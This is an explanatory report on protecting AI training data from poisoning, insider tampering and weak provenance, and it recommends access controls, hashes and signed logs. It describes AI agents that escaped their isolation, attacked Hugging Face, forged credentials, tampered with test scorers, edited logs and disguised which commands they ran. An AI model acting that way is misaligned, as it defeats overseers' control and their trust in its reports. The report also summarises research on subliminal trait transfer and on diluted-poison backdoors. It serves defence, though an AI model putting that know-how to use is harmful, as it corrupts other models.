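In their best-known experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any response that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after fine-tuning than before.

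The researchers also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, to check that training on numbers wasn't itself responsible. Nature Asia reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. In another experiment, students of a teacher that had learned to behave harmfully also gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

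The proposed explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. Training the teacher to favour owls moves its weights in some direction. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction, so it acquires some of the teacher's other traits.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered examples per teacher and confirmed the effect, but found that its strength varied widely. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students named a few animals less often when their teachers favoured those animals.

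### Does the student need the same base model?

The effect also depends on how the developer trains and tests the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one test, a student with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

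In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. Most of their models had only 160 million parameters and no chat training. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparable control student did, and by how much.

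| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

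The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually tiny without one and may vanish in larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between versions of OLMo and Qwen with about seven billion parameters. Students trained on the other model's numbers named the target animal about as often as before, or less often.

Text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden preferences in ordinary written answers could pass between different models and survive all 11 data-level defences tested.

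### Why filters miss it

A content filter looks for examples that mention the trait, but in subliminal learning the information lies in small statistical patterns spread over thousands of examples, none suspicious by itself. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher model from those generated by a control teacher. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

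The pattern can be fairly simple, at least in small models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher used each number, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three Pythia models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect.

Gisler and colleagues tried a task closer to real synthetic data. They had versions of GPT-4.1 nano that favoured a particular animal paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A model then removed all but the almost perfectly faithful paraphrases, and keyword filters removed references to the animal. Student models still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control and eagles 11.1 points more often, though the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

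The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, almost as much as before. A reviewer reading that dataset would have expected it to make the student dislike dolphins.

Filters that look for the statistical pattern may do better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer in a Qwen model without making it worse at its intended task. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a way to recover a description of the hidden trait from the dataset. Both methods are a few months old, so it's too early to know how well they would work against someone trying to evade them.

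### Recording which model wrote the data

The same dataset could affect one developer's model but not another's, depending on their base models. A buyer can't judge that risk without knowing which model generated the data. The provenance record should therefore include the model's name and exact version, any fine-tuning, and the instructions it was given. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly could still work where content filters fail.

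Testing the generating model might not be enough, though. Tang and colleagues trained several teacher models to show a preference for bears, using documents that stated the preference in different places. When the statement came at the start of each document, the teachers' preference was about as strong as when it came at the end, but they passed on much less of it to models trained on their output. A buyer who tested only the teachers' preference would have missed this difference, so the record should ideally cover the generating model's own training data as well.

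A model can also influence data that it didn't write. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, which builds training data from pairs in an existing preference dataset. A model with a particular bias scores the pairs, and the ones that agree with it go into the new dataset. Each selected pair would match the original exactly, and a record of only the pairs' source would omit the model that chose them.

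Sellers may have commercial reasons to withhold this information. In 2023, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, but Mahari and colleagues found that at least one model licensed for commercial use had been trained on such output. A supplier of such data would be unlikely to want to name the model that generated it.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

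Developers often mix purchased data with their own. The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber any poisoned examples, but *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can backfire.

In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on programming tests after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when it received that instruction, a rate similar to the original model's. When the researchers added enough clean examples with an ordinary instruction to reduce the poisoned share of the data to 20%, the rate rose to 16%. The rate under the ordinary instruction didn't change.

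Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples change what the model associates with the bad behaviour. In the poisoned data, the task and the unusual instruction always appear together, so the model can link the behaviour to the task. Once the model has also seen the task without the behaviour, the instruction predicts the behaviour better than the task does, and it starts to work as a trigger.

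The experiments used small models and datasets built to produce the effect, so they don't show how often it happens by accident. But they do show that checking each purchase separately can miss a backdoor. A supplier could train a test model on its dataset, find nothing wrong and certify the data in good faith, and the buyer could still create a backdoor by adding clean data. To catch that, the buyer would have to test a model trained on the final mixture.

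## Insiders, stolen accounts and control of write access

A developer that collects accurate pages and buys accurate labels can still train on false data if someone changes the files after they arrive. That could be an employee, an intruder using an employee's account, or an AI agent the company allows to work on its systems.

### What an insider can change

An outsider has to get text past moderators, a crawler and several filters. They would need about 190,000 attempts at planting a web comment to get 250 documents into a training set, going by Graf and colleagues' estimate. Someone who can write to the cleaned dataset only has to change 250 documents, and no filter will examine them again.

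Insiders can also read the dataset before deciding what to change. They could find and alter every page that gives the dose of the pharmacist's painkiller, leaving no correct version to contradict the false one. With preference data, they could reverse the labels that matter most, which *SAFER* found more damaging than reversing labels at random.

Changing the filter settings can bias a dataset without altering any document. An insider who adjusted the quality scores for web pages could remove a health agency's pages on a painkiller and repeat a page that gives the wrong dose. A search for altered text would find nothing, because every page would match its original.

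The order of the training data also matters, because later clean examples can undo the effect of poisoned ones. An insider who controls the order could put the poisoned examples last.

If the insider can also edit the log of changes, they can delete the entry for their own change or put a colleague's name on it.

### A valid hash for a tampered file

Suppose a company computes a cryptographic hash of its cleaned dataset at six every evening, so that anyone who uses the file later can confirm that it hasn't changed. If an employee doubles a painkiller dose in the file at two in the afternoon, that evening's hash will be computed from the altered file. Later checks can detect only changes made after six, so they won't reveal the employee's edit.

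Hashing the data on arrival would help detect tampering, but curation then legitimately changes nearly all of it. The company therefore needs a new hash after each step, and whoever controls a step can tamper with the data before the system computes that step's hash.

Public datasets are also vulnerable to insiders and stolen accounts. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the maintainers of web datasets are honest, and their main remedy relies on them to publish correct hashes. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder using the maintainer's account, could replace both an image's address and its hash, and the developer's software would accept the new image.

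### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It said the tampering had affected a research project but no official projects or other business.

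The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and rejected the claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a ruling that also made Tian forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

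Tian says he used a program written by GPT to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, and denies touching anyone else's experiments. Five former colleagues have signed a much longer list of changes they say he made from March to the end of July 2024. The table gives the main ones, as described in Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026).

| What the colleagues say Tian altered | Effect they describe |
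|---|---|
| Weights of the text encoder, which turns text into numbers for the model | Random noise in the encoder used for training |
| The optimiser, which decides how each update moves the weights | Training moved towards larger errors |
| The size of each update | Twice the intended size, while the log showed normal values |
| The shuffling of the training data | A different order in each run, so the team couldn't reproduce a fault |
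| The synchronisation of machines | Occasional frozen jobs |

Even if all of this is true, it was sabotage of training rather than data poisoning, because nothing on the list changed a stored example. The noise in the text encoder comes closest, since it would have distorted the text on its way into the model, but the text on disk would have stayed correct and a hash of the dataset would still have matched. A company therefore has to protect its code and any helper models as carefully as its data.

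凤凰网科技 checked the backgrounds of three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of Goku, the video project that they say was the main target. That is good evidence that they were in a position to know, but it doesn't confirm every item on their list.

According to the colleagues' account, the team discovered the tampering by chance on 30 July, when someone noticed strange edits on one machine to the code that feeds examples to the model. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder. Until then, he had been attending the team's meetings to work out what was going wrong.

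The colleagues took about four months to trace faults that were disrupting their work, if their dates are right. They would have had much less reason to look for a backdoor that left ordinary performance unchanged.

### Deleted data and a hidden recorder

An engineer in Beijing destroyed another department's training data. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that his own department had moved to new servers and that the company had barred everyone in it from using the old ones. On 3 September 2024, he logged in with his old password, which still worked, and entered a command to delete everything in the other department's folder.

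The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's operations staff stopped it. The folder held several of the company's own models for generating and rendering 3D objects, and their training data. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes. The engineer received a prison sentence of five years and ten months, and a court dismissed his appeal in June 2026. Deletion on this scale stops work, so it is much easier to discover than a few altered documents.

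Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices, and authorities arrested an employee for allegedly hiding it in an executive meeting room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers said the case showed AI companies need tighter control over what employees can access. The case concerns secrets, and the allegation involves no change to training data. Limits on write access would not have prevented the alleged act, because hiding a recorder in a meeting room doesn't require write access.

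There is no confirmed public case of an insider poisoning the training data of a major AI model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies seldom publish their internal investigations, and the experiments in earlier sections suggest that a poisoned model can pass the usual tests.

### AI agents with access

An agent that cleans data or runs experiments needs access to files and computers, just as an employee does. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks went far beyond the access it had intended them to have.

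*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the dataset host. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation.

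The attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. The report says the agents' activity did not affect customer data. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says they forged administrator credentials for an internal service on 13 July and eventually gained access to a cluster of computers. A different internal model was involved by 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and halted the tests.

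Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes agents taking data from Hugging Face and trying to get deeper access, but not altering anyone's dataset. However, the investigators were not asked to establish the full extent of the break-in or to examine the later events at OpenAI.

Many of the agents tried to tamper with a test's scorer, and an agent could use the same kind of access to influence training. In reinforcement learning, an agent that could change the grader would have much the same power as a labeller who swaps preferences.

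### Dividing access between three roles

To see what access controls can prevent, suppose an online pharmacy trains its chatbot in three stages. A collector copies web pages and company records into a raw store. A curator designs the filters that turn this raw data into a cleaned dataset. A trainer uses that dataset to update the model. Each could be a person or an AI agent.

If they all share one account, any of them can change the painkiller's dose at any stage. Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its work requires:

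| Role | Raw store | Filter code and settings | Cleaned dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Can add files but not change them | No access | No access | No access |
| Curator | Can read | Can change | Can read | No access |
| Trainer | No access | No access | Can read | Can update |

In this design, software applies the filters and writes the cleaned dataset, so nobody edits it by hand. Neither the trainer nor the collector can alter a document once it has been collected. A curator who wants to change the share of false pages has to change the filter code, where someone may notice. But the collector can still add false pages, and the curator can still write a filter that removes accurate ones.

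The main drawback is that corrections take longer. A trainer who finds a garbled page has to ask the curator to change the code and run the filters again. Under pressure, a manager may grant the trainer direct access for a day and forget to withdraw it.

It is also hard to know everything a permission allows. The agents in the July incident exchanged messages through an internal service that OpenAI had given them for ordinary work and that wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

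Separating duties means that no one person holds two roles that would let them both tamper with the data and hide the tampering. If the curator also wrote the chatbot's test questions, for example, they could leave out any about the painkiller. A large company can give that job to someone else, but a team of three may have nobody to spare. The separation also fails if the administrator who assigns roles can take all of them, so changes to permissions need the same protection as changes to data.

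### Approval by a second person

The pharmacy could require a second person to approve every change to the filters before it takes effect. This would stop a dishonest curator acting alone and an intruder who had stolen only the curator's password.

The approver can't check a large dataset by reading it. Olmo 3's final pretraining mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, which would take a century to read at one per second. Checking a random sample is little better. If 250 of those documents had been altered and the approver read 10,000, the chance of seeing even one altered document would be:

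10,000 × 250 ÷ 3,150,000,000 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

It is more useful to show the approver the new code and a list of the documents it changes. If a curator proposes a fix for garbled accents and the list shows that it also changes painkiller doses on 250 pages, the approver will probably notice. But if the fix changes 50 million pages, those 250 will be hard to find.

Reviewing takes skilled staff away from other work. Forty changes a day at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, and a tired approver may start to rely on the curator's description of each change. The July incident shows why that is risky. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt, but a malicious code change with a misleading description was representative of the worst cases.

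Collusion defeats the rule completely, and so does an attacker who steals both accounts. How much protection it gives against theft depends on whether the two accounts are likely to fall together:

chance of losing both = chance of losing the first × chance of losing the second once the first is lost

Suppose the curator's and approver's accounts each have a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are unrelated, the chance that both are stolen is 0.01%. But if both people receive the same fraudulent email, and the approver falls for it 30% of the time when the curator does, the chance is 0.3%, or thirty times as high. Requiring approval from a separate device with a physical security key would make theft harder, but it wouldn't stop two people who had agreed to cooperate.

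Two AI agents probably provide less protection than two people. If both run on the same model, an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the other, and they may share any backdoor. Agents may also cooperate more readily than people. In the July incident, one agent gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A human approver, or at least a different model, would be a more independent check on an agent's changes.

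### Passwords and keys that expire

A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves to a computer that a user has permission. Many credentials work until somebody cancels them, which is how the Beijing engineer got back into servers he was no longer allowed to use. If the pharmacy issued credentials that lasted an hour and checked the person's current role before each renewal, a former curator's access would end without anyone remembering to remove it. A key copied from an old laptop would also have expired.

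Login expiry helps less against an intruder who is already logged in, because an hour is plenty of time to change a dose. It also doesn't necessarily stop a command that is already running. The Beijing deletion could have continued all night after the engineer's login expired, unless the servers were set up to end his commands at the same time.

Short-lived credentials also make an organization dependent on the system that issues them. If that system breaks down, nobody can work. A training run that lasts for weeks has to renew its access automatically. An attacker who takes over the issuing system can create new credentials at will. Agents forged administrator credentials in the July incident, so this risk is real.

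### Logs that insiders can't edit

To find out who made a change that got past these controls, the pharmacy needs a log that cannot be edited by the people whose actions it records. NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version, and that organisations record changes in a signed database that only accepts additions. The aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data", which does not cover entities working together.

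The July incident was an unplanned test of such a log. Agents altered some activity logs they could reach, but the transcripts of their work came from a different source, and the investigators didn't see them succeed in editing that source. Still, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were small tests. Keeping a log out of an insider's reach therefore protects the entries already in it, but doesn't ensure that new entries are accurate.

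The ByteDance case shows the same difference, if the colleagues' account is correct. The training program's own log showed normal values because somebody had altered the program that wrote it. The machine's login records, which a separate part of the system kept, pointed to a suspect.

A log can also identify the wrong person. If an intruder uses the curator's account, the log will show the curator's name, and the pharmacy will need other evidence, such as which device the login came from. Storing the log costs much less than employing people to read it, but if nobody reads it, the pharmacy may learn of a change only after it has trained the model.

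The table shows whose accounts an attacker would need, as the pharmacy adds each control, to change the painkiller's dose through the filter code and then to remove the evidence.

| Controls in place | Accounts needed to change the dose | Accounts needed to remove the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One shared account | The shared account | The same account |
| Least privilege and separate duties | The curator's | The curator's, if curators can edit the log |
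| Approval by a second person as well | The curator's and the approver's | Either one, if both can edit the log |
| A separately run log as well | The curator's and the approver's | The log administrator's, if the log allows deletions at all |

These counts are correct only if the pharmacy also requires a second person to approve changes to permissions. Otherwise, an attacker with one administrator's account could take on every role in the table.

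## Recording and checking where data came from

A log of changes is useful only to people who trust its keeper, and a buyer or regulator may have little reason to trust that keeper. Hashes, digital signatures, hash trees and append-only logs let outsiders check parts of the record themselves.

Suppose the online pharmacy plans to start training its chatbot on Wednesday, using four files: web pages, support tickets, questions and answers from a supplier, and synthetic examples. The curator finishes the dataset on Monday. On Tuesday night, somebody opens the supplier's file and changes the highest safe dose listed for a painkiller from 500 to 5,000 milligrams.

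### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, returns 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or a terabyte of text. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible codes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident, and there is no publicly known practical way to build a second file that matches a given code.

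The pharmacy computes the code for the supplier's file on Monday and again on Wednesday. Matching codes would mean the file hadn't changed. The two codes differ, so the pharmacy knows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or whether the change was a correction.

Whoever changed the file might also replace the stored code with one computed from the altered version. A digital signature prevents this. The curator keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone.

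1. The curator's software computes the file's hash.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature.
3. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can check that all three fit together.

An intruder can compute a new hash after changing the data, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. The signature therefore proves that someone with the key signed exactly this data, but not that they had read it or that they were the curator rather than a thief.

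People who check a signature also need to know whose key it is. The NSA encourages organisations to use certificate authorities, which confirm who owns a public key. It also recommends signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and NIST (2026) said in December that it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards.

### Finding one changed file among four

With a single hash for the whole dataset, the pharmacy would learn on Wednesday that something had changed but not where. A hash tree also locates the change:

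1. Hash each of the four files.
2. Join the codes for files 1 and 2 and hash the result, then do the same for files 3 and 4.
3. Join the two new codes and hash them again. The final code is called the root.

The codes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| What the code covers | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| File 1, web pages | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| File 2, support tickets | b902 | b902 |
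| File 3, supplier's questions and answers | 41fd | **c87a** |
| File 4, synthetic examples | e6a8 | e6a8 |
| Files 1 and 2 | 3d57 | 3d57 |
| Files 3 and 4 | 9b0c | **06e1** |
| All four files (the root) | f218 | **5ad4** |

The pharmacy starts with the root, which has changed. Of the two codes below it, only the one for files 3 and 4 has changed, and of those two files, only file 3 has changed. This method saves little work with four files, but it would find one altered document among the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3's pretraining mix in 32 steps.

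A tree can also prove that a file belongs to a dataset without revealing the rest. Suppose the supplier wants to know whether Monday's dataset included its file exactly as delivered. The pharmacy sends it two codes, e6a8 and 3d57, but none of the other three files. The supplier hashes its own copy of the file and gets 41fd. It joins that to e6a8 and hashes the result, which gives 9b0c, then joins 3d57 to 9b0c and hashes again. If this gives f218, the root that the curator signed on Monday, the file was in the dataset.

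For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, this proof would need 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. A full list of the documents' hashes would take up about 100 gigabytes.

Proving that a file is absent is harder. If the pharmacy sorts the hashes before it builds the tree, it can show two neighbouring hashes that the missing one would fall between. But this rules out only an exact copy. A poisoned article with one comma moved has a different hash, so the proof would not show whether that version is in the data.

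### Recording the order of events

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Curator signs the dataset with root f218 | None |
| 2, Tuesday | Approver signs a change to the test questions | Hash of entry 1 |
| 3, Wednesday | Trainer loads the dataset with root 5ad4 | Hash of entry 2 |

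The root changed between entries 1 and 3, and no entry records why. That is enough reason to stop the training run and look for the cause.

If somebody later rewrites entry 1 to say 5ad4, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entry 2 as well, and then entry 3. The people who run the log could rewrite them all, so the pharmacy should regularly send the newest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor, who can use that one hash to detect a change to any earlier entry.

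Entry 3 must have been written after entry 2, because it contains entry 2's hash, which nobody could have computed before entry 2 existed. The dates are less certain, since they depend on the clock of whoever wrote each entry.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show them to different people, who can catch this by comparing the newest hashes they have received. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of this kind for datasets distributed as lists of links, modelled on the logs that already track websites' security certificates. If every list of addresses, captions and hashes had to appear in the log, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account couldn't secretly send one developer a different list. Outsiders could also check the log for wrong captions and expired addresses. The researchers suggest a similar log for the programs that download the images, so that nobody can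 secretly give a few users a malicious version.

| Tool | What it proves | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Sameness: the file matches the one that produced the hash | That the stored hash is the original |
| Digital signature | Approval: the holder of a key approved exactly this data | That the owner kept the key secret |
| Hash tree | Membership: the file was in the dataset behind a particular root | That the root is the original |
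| Append-only log | Order: one entry came after another, and nobody has altered either since | That somebody outside kept a recent hash |

A false statement can pass all of these checks. If the supplier had got the dose wrong before Monday, every code would still have matched. The codes would also match if an insider altered the data before signing it, or if the data included a reading from a thermometer that somebody had warmed.

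### What strict checking costs

Hashes are a reliable defence against split-view poisoning, in which the content at a listed address changes before a developer downloads it. But they also reject harmless changes. To measure how many, Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), a dataset of 3.3 million images, with what they found at the same addresses in 2023.

| Images | Number | Share of the original dataset |
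|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online, with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Still online, with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% |

A developer who insisted on matching hashes would have thrown away 62% of the images that were still available. Websites often crop, resize or re-encode their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. A search of the same dataset for malicious changes found no clear examples, so the 1.8 million mismatched images probably contained little or no poison.

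Even when a dataset comes with hashes, people often don't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the older datasets in the study, contain pictures of faces and already included hashes, but neither had an official download program. Of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, only one could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program.

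Dataset maintainers could avoid the problem by hosting the images themselves, as one large photograph collection does. Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most datasets, for the same reasons that maintainers publish lists of links.

### Why looser matching can be fooled

Perceptual hashes give similar codes to images that look alike, so they tolerate re-encoding and resizing. One simple kind shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. Two pictures match if their 64-digit codes differ in only a few places.

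In a photograph of a painkiller packet, the printed dose might cover a small part of one square. Somebody who didn't know the check existed could change 500 to 5,000 without altering any of the 64 digits, and the check would accept the picture.

An attacker who does know can start with a completely different picture and adjust its pixels until its code is close enough to the original's. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work on fooling perceptual hashes and conclude that switching to these hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" split-view poisoning. They did not run such an attack themselves, and they leave open how well other forms of looser matching might work.

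A developer could use both kinds of check. Images with matching hashes would go straight into the training set. The rest would go in only if they passed a looser check and came from a domain that hadn't changed owners. This would recover many of the 1.8 million harmless images while making it harder to tamper with the data through an expired domain, but it would still miss a site whose long-standing owner swapped the pictures.

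### What the security agencies recommend

The NSA issued its May 2025 guidance jointly with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other partners. It is non-binding and mainly for organisations that use AI in government, defence and critical infrastructure.

The agencies recommend an append-only database of signed revisions. Every lasting change, even one as small as cropping an image, should create a new entry that describes it. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

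In the pharmacy's case, this would have stopped training from starting, because Tuesday's edit would have had no signature from anyone authorised to make it.

Storing the hashes would also be practical. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents, and a 32-byte hash for each would take up about eight terabytes. Keeping every version of every document would take much more space. A developer could instead keep the original files and the exact filter code, then rerun the code whenever somebody needs an intermediate version.

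The guidance acknowledges that organisations sometimes have to delete old data, which conflicts with a database that only accepts additions. One way to handle this is to delete the document but keep its hash and an entry recording who deleted it.

The agencies want suppliers' certificates to start with the people who first compile a dataset, because everyone who uses it later inherits their mistakes. These certificates cover only known problems. A developer that builds on somebody else's model should get similar assurances about that model's training data.

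Certificates of this kind mainly establish who is responsible if something goes wrong. The agencies describe filtering malicious data as "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical. Ideally, they would also like suppliers to provide test results for their filters. These results would be more informative than a certificate alone, provided the tests included poisoned data designed to get past filters.

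The agencies are most cautious about data from general crawls, which has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until somebody builds a system for establishing trust in it. A hospital fine-tuning a model could follow this advice and still depend on a crawl indirectly if it started from a model like Olmo 3, whose pretraining tokens came mostly from web pages.

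### Trusting what many sites repeat

The main advice for organisations that use crawled data is to rely on consensus. The NSA gives the example of a developer who accepts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Carlini and colleagues had already suggested this, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one.

Requiring a claim to appear on several sites would stop someone who controlled a single lapsed domain, but it would do much less against people who post the same thing in many places. If a developer accepted a medical claim only when it appeared on at least ten sites, an attacker could set up 12 sites for about $120 a year, at $10 per domain. The Pravda network, with millions of articles spread over many sites, could have met a much higher threshold.

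The developer could count owners instead of sites, looking for shared servers, similar registration details or articles that appear on the same day. But owners can hide these links, and comments planted on 12 unrelated websites would still look like 12 independent sources because the sites have different owners.

Poisoning also tends to rely on repetition. The gibberish backdoor needed about 250 documents in which the same trigger preceded nonsense. If those documents came from 250 different sites, a program that judged patterns by how often they appeared would treat this one as well supported.

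The rule also discards accurate information that few sites have published. If the official dose of a painkiller changes, hundreds of sites may still have the old figure while only three have the new one. A developer who required ten sites to agree would keep the old dose and drop the new one. The rule would do the most harm in data voids, which are already the easiest for propagandists to dominate.

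The rule is also difficult to apply to ordinary text. Two accurate pages about a painkiller may share no sentences, so software has to decide whether they make the same claim. A developer that removes near-identical pages first, as the Olmo 3 team did, also loses much of the evidence of how many sites repeated a claim. Carlini and colleagues note that any consensus method has to suit how the developer uses the data, and they leave the details to future work.

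Comparing sources for agreement therefore seems more useful for flagging claims to review than for deciding which to keep. A claim about a medicine is worth checking if it appears on only one site or suddenly appears on 200, but neither pattern shows whether the claim is true.

### Documentation, credentials and proofs of training

Hashes and signatures don't explain what a dataset contains or how somebody made it. Other kinds of record cover parts of that history.

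| Record | What it contains | Who has to be trusted | How far people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | A written account of the data's sources, purpose and processing | Whoever wrote it | Common, but often incomplete |
| Content credentials | Signed details of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file | The person, device or software that signed them | NSA recommends them, but most web text and many images have none |
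| Proof of training data | Evidence that training on particular data produced a particular model | The verifier, or the maker of the chip that did the training | Mostly research |

**Dataset documentation** is the easiest to produce. One form, the data statement, describes a dataset in enough detail for developers to judge where results based on it might apply and what biases it could introduce. Without one, a developer might not know whether a column of doses is in grams or milligrams. The NSA warns that attackers can also tamper with the description. Changing "grams" to "milligrams" there could mislead a developer as badly as changing every number in the column, so the documentation needs a signature too.

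Many datasets lack even basic documentation, as the missing licences in the 2023 audit of fine-tuning datasets showed.

**Content credentials** stay with an individual file. A camera might sign a photograph when somebody takes it, and editing software might add a signed entry recording the crop. Anyone who receives the photograph can check both signatures without contacting the camera maker or the software company. The agencies note that credentials alone don't establish whether the content is true. For example, a genuine photograph of a misprinted packet would have valid credentials.

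Credentials are easy to lose. A website may strip them when it compresses an image, and a screenshot doesn't include them. Developers often resize images before training, which can also remove credentials, so they have to check and record them first. A missing credential is weak evidence of tampering, because many honest files have none.

**Proof-of-training-data schemes** are meant to show that a model was trained on a particular dataset. In a typical design, the developer builds a hash tree of the training data and publishes the root before training. The developer also records the order of the examples and saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. A verifier later chooses a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy.

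Checking only a few intervals saves computing power but can miss small changes. If a developer divided its training into 1,000 intervals and secretly added poisoned examples in one of them, a verifier who repeated ten would have a 1% chance of choosing the right one:

10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, or 1%

If the developer had spread the examples over 250 intervals, the verifier would have about a 94% chance of repeating at least one of those intervals. Even then, the verifier might not notice a difference, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The verifier has to allow for these small discrepancies, which could hide the effect of a few examples.

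The verifier also needs to see the training data, which developers regard as a trade secret. A developer could instead train the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can sign a statement identifying the files that went into it. The verifier would then have to trust the enclave's manufacturer rather than inspect the data.

Even a perfect proof would cover only what happened after the developer published the root. The dose changed on Tuesday night, before the root was published, so the pharmacy could prove on Wednesday that it had trained on exactly the altered dataset.

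### The EU's public summaries

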